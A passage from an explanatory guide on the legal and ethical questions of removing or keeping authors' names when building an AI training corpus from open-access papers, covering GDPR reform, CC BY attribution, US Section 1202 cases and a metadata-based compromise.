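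The other part concerns AI directly. In June the Council's presidency wanted only a recital saying that AI development may count as a legitimate interest. The position that member states agreed on 21 October 2026 has a full article on it, Article 88bis. The privacy campaign group noyb gives a hostile reading of this article in *AI* (2026), saying that it makes almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful automatically, without the weighing in step 3 above. noyb acknowledges that the text refers to the existing right to object, but does not consider this a real safeguard. White describes the same provisions as clarifying the legal ground while keeping appropriate safeguards.

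None of this was law in early December 2026, so the GDPR's existing rules still applied. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament have to wait until Parliament has its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks had stopped because its largest group, the EPP, was split.

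### Attribution under Creative Commons licences

Many open-access papers carry the Creative Commons Attribution licence, known as CC BY. It lets anybody copy, change and share a work, commercially or not, provided that they give credit. Under version 4.0, somebody who shares the work has to:

- identify the authors, if the licensor supplied their names;
- keep any copyright notice and the notice about the licence;
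- link to the original, where that is reasonably practicable;
- state whether they changed the work.

Publishing a corpus counts as sharing the papers in it. A builder who strips the bylines and offers the text for download, with no other record of the authors, appears to break the licence. A breach ends the licence automatically, but it is reinstated if the builder fixes the problem within 30 days of discovering it.

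The licence allows credit in any reasonable manner, such as a link to a page with the required information. The Semantic Scholar IDs in peS2o might satisfy this, since each leads to a record with the authors' names. A dataset builder who deleted the IDs to protect the authors would lose that defence.

Training a model in private is not sharing, so it doesn't trigger the duty to credit authors. Whether releasing the model shares the papers it was trained on is disputed, and the answer may depend on how much of them it can reproduce. The licence conditions also don't apply where copyright law already permits the use, for example under the EU's text and data mining exceptions or fair use in the United States.

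Under CC BY, an author can ask for credit under a pseudonym or ask a user to remove their name, and the user then has to do so as far as is reasonably practicable. The licence doesn't cover privacy rights, so one person's choice of CC BY doesn't permit anyone to process another person's personal data.

### Names as copyright management information

American law protects authors' names more directly. Section 1202 of Title 17 of the United States Code, the copyright statute, protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, its author's name, its terms of use and identifying numbers that refer to these. The definition excludes personal information about a work's users but not about its authors, so the section protects the bylines that a privacy filter detects.

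Section 1202(b) of the US Copyright Act forbids intentionally removing copyright management information, such as an author's name, without permission from the copyright owner or the law. It also forbids distributing copies of works while knowing that somebody has removed this information without such permission. In both cases, the defendant must know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that the removal or distribution will cause, help or conceal copyright infringement.

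Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each of the 8.2 million full papers in peS2o as a violation, the minimum would exceed $20 billion. That outcome is unlikely, but the possibility helps explain why publishers bring these claims.

Trial judges have decided them in different ways:

| Case | Ruling on the removal claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Story v. OpenAI, New York | Dismissed, November 2024 | No concrete harm |
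| The Intercept v. OpenAI, New York | Allowed to proceed, November 2024 | Harm similar to copyright infringement |
| Doe v. GitHub, California | Dismissed, 2024 | Output not identical to the original code |
| Kadrey v. Meta, California | Meta won, June 2025 | Training was fair use |

Raw Story and its sister site AlterNet sued OpenAI, alleging that it had removed authors' names, titles and copyright notices from thousands of articles before training on them. They did not sue for copyright infringement. Judge Colleen McMahon found no harm that gave them standing, because they had not shown that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles without the names, and she thought it unlikely to do so. In her view, their real objection was that OpenAI had used the articles without paying. In April 2025 she refused to let them file a revised complaint.

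The Intercept, another news site, made almost the same claim in the same court. Judge Jed Rakoff let the removal claim against OpenAI go ahead, and explained his reasons in February 2025. He dismissed the distribution claim and all claims against Microsoft. The Intercept relied partly on OpenAI's description of the programs it used to separate an article's main text from the rest of the web page. GROBID similarly separates a paper's byline from its paragraphs. In April 2025 a judicial panel assigned a group of copyright suits against OpenAI, including The Intercept's, to a single New York judge for pre-trial proceedings.

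In the GitHub case, programmers complained that the Copilot coding assistant reproduced their code without the licence notices. Judge Jon Tigar held that the section applies only to identical copies, and the programmers took that question to the federal appeals court for the western states. If other courts adopt his rule, a model that paraphrases a paper without naming its authors would not violate the section.

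The alleged motive in the Meta case comes closest to that of a privacy filter. A group of authors claimed that Meta had stripped copyright notices from pirated books. In March 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria found it plausible that Meta did this to keep its model from printing the notices and revealing what it had been trained on. In June he ruled for Meta on this claim. He had found the training to be fair use on the evidence before him, so there was no infringement to conceal.

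A builder who removes authors' names to stop a model from repeating them has an innocent motive, but the removal has the same effect that Chhabria first thought suspicious. If training on the corpus or publishing it infringes copyright, removing the names might look like concealment. The safest approach is to remove names only from papers the builder may lawfully use and to keep a public record of where the text came from.

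### Whether to keep scholars' names

One argument for keeping the names is that authors sign papers publicly to take credit and responsibility, and appointments and promotions depend on that credit. Names also help readers trace claims. If a model's output includes Brown and Petrova's finding that night shifts slow reactions, a reader needs to find out whose study that was, whether anybody has disputed it and whether a journal has retracted it. A model trained on text without names cannot generate their names as the source of the data.

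Leaving names in training text gives most researchers little credit, because models can rarely attribute a little-cited paper correctly. The main beneficiaries are famous researchers, who need the credit least. The argument that names help trace claims is stronger for names inside sentences, since a citation such as "Brown and Petrova (2019)" ties a finding to a study.

The case for removal is that authors agreed to have their names and email addresses published, but not used to train AI models. A model can give a stranger an address that an author printed in a journal for colleagues. Names that often appear alongside a topic also help models recognise anonymous reviews by the same people. A researcher who works on a contested subject, such as animal experiments, may have good reason to dislike both possibilities.

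Other people named in a paper are also in a different position from its authors. Ada Flynn may have agreed to the journal printing her name, but she gains no professional credit from it, and the study may reveal information about her health, which the GDPR protects more strictly. May Torres, the proofreader, falls somewhere between Flynn and the authors. She might welcome the thanks but probably never thought about a training corpus.

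### Credit in the metadata, contact details out of the text

These arguments concern different people and different details, so a builder does not have to choose one rule for all of them. A middle course is to take contact details and participants' names out of the training text, leave citations in it, and store the authors' names in a separate field. For the fictional paper the record might be:

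- **Text:** the title and paragraphs, with "Brown and Petrova (2019)" in place and "Ada Flynn" replaced by "one participant".
- **Authors:** Jane Young, Omar Rahimi, P. K. Osei.
- **Source:** a link to the published paper.
- **Licence:** CC BY 4.0.
- **Changes:** byline, contact line, participant's name and reference list removed.

This record supplies the credit that CC BY requires when the builder shares the corpus. It also gives the builder a good argument against a claim under Section 1202, which covers information conveyed "in connection with" copies of a work, whether or not it is inside the text. peS2o is already close to this arrangement, although its IDs point to the authors instead of naming them and its text still has some email addresses.

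The authors field is still personal data, so the builder needs a legal basis under the GDPR for keeping it. But the field makes some duties easier to fulfil. If Omar Rahimi objects to the use of his papers, the builder can find them by his name instead of first searching other databases for his publications. The GDPR does not require anyone to keep identifying details just to answer such requests, so credit is the stronger legal reason for keeping the field.

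A model trained only on the text field is not trained on the byline, so it cannot credit the authors by itself, and other software has to do so afterwards. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data, and a tool like this could show the authors' names beside a matching passage. It would miss paraphrases, though, and a model is most likely to paraphrase Young's findings.
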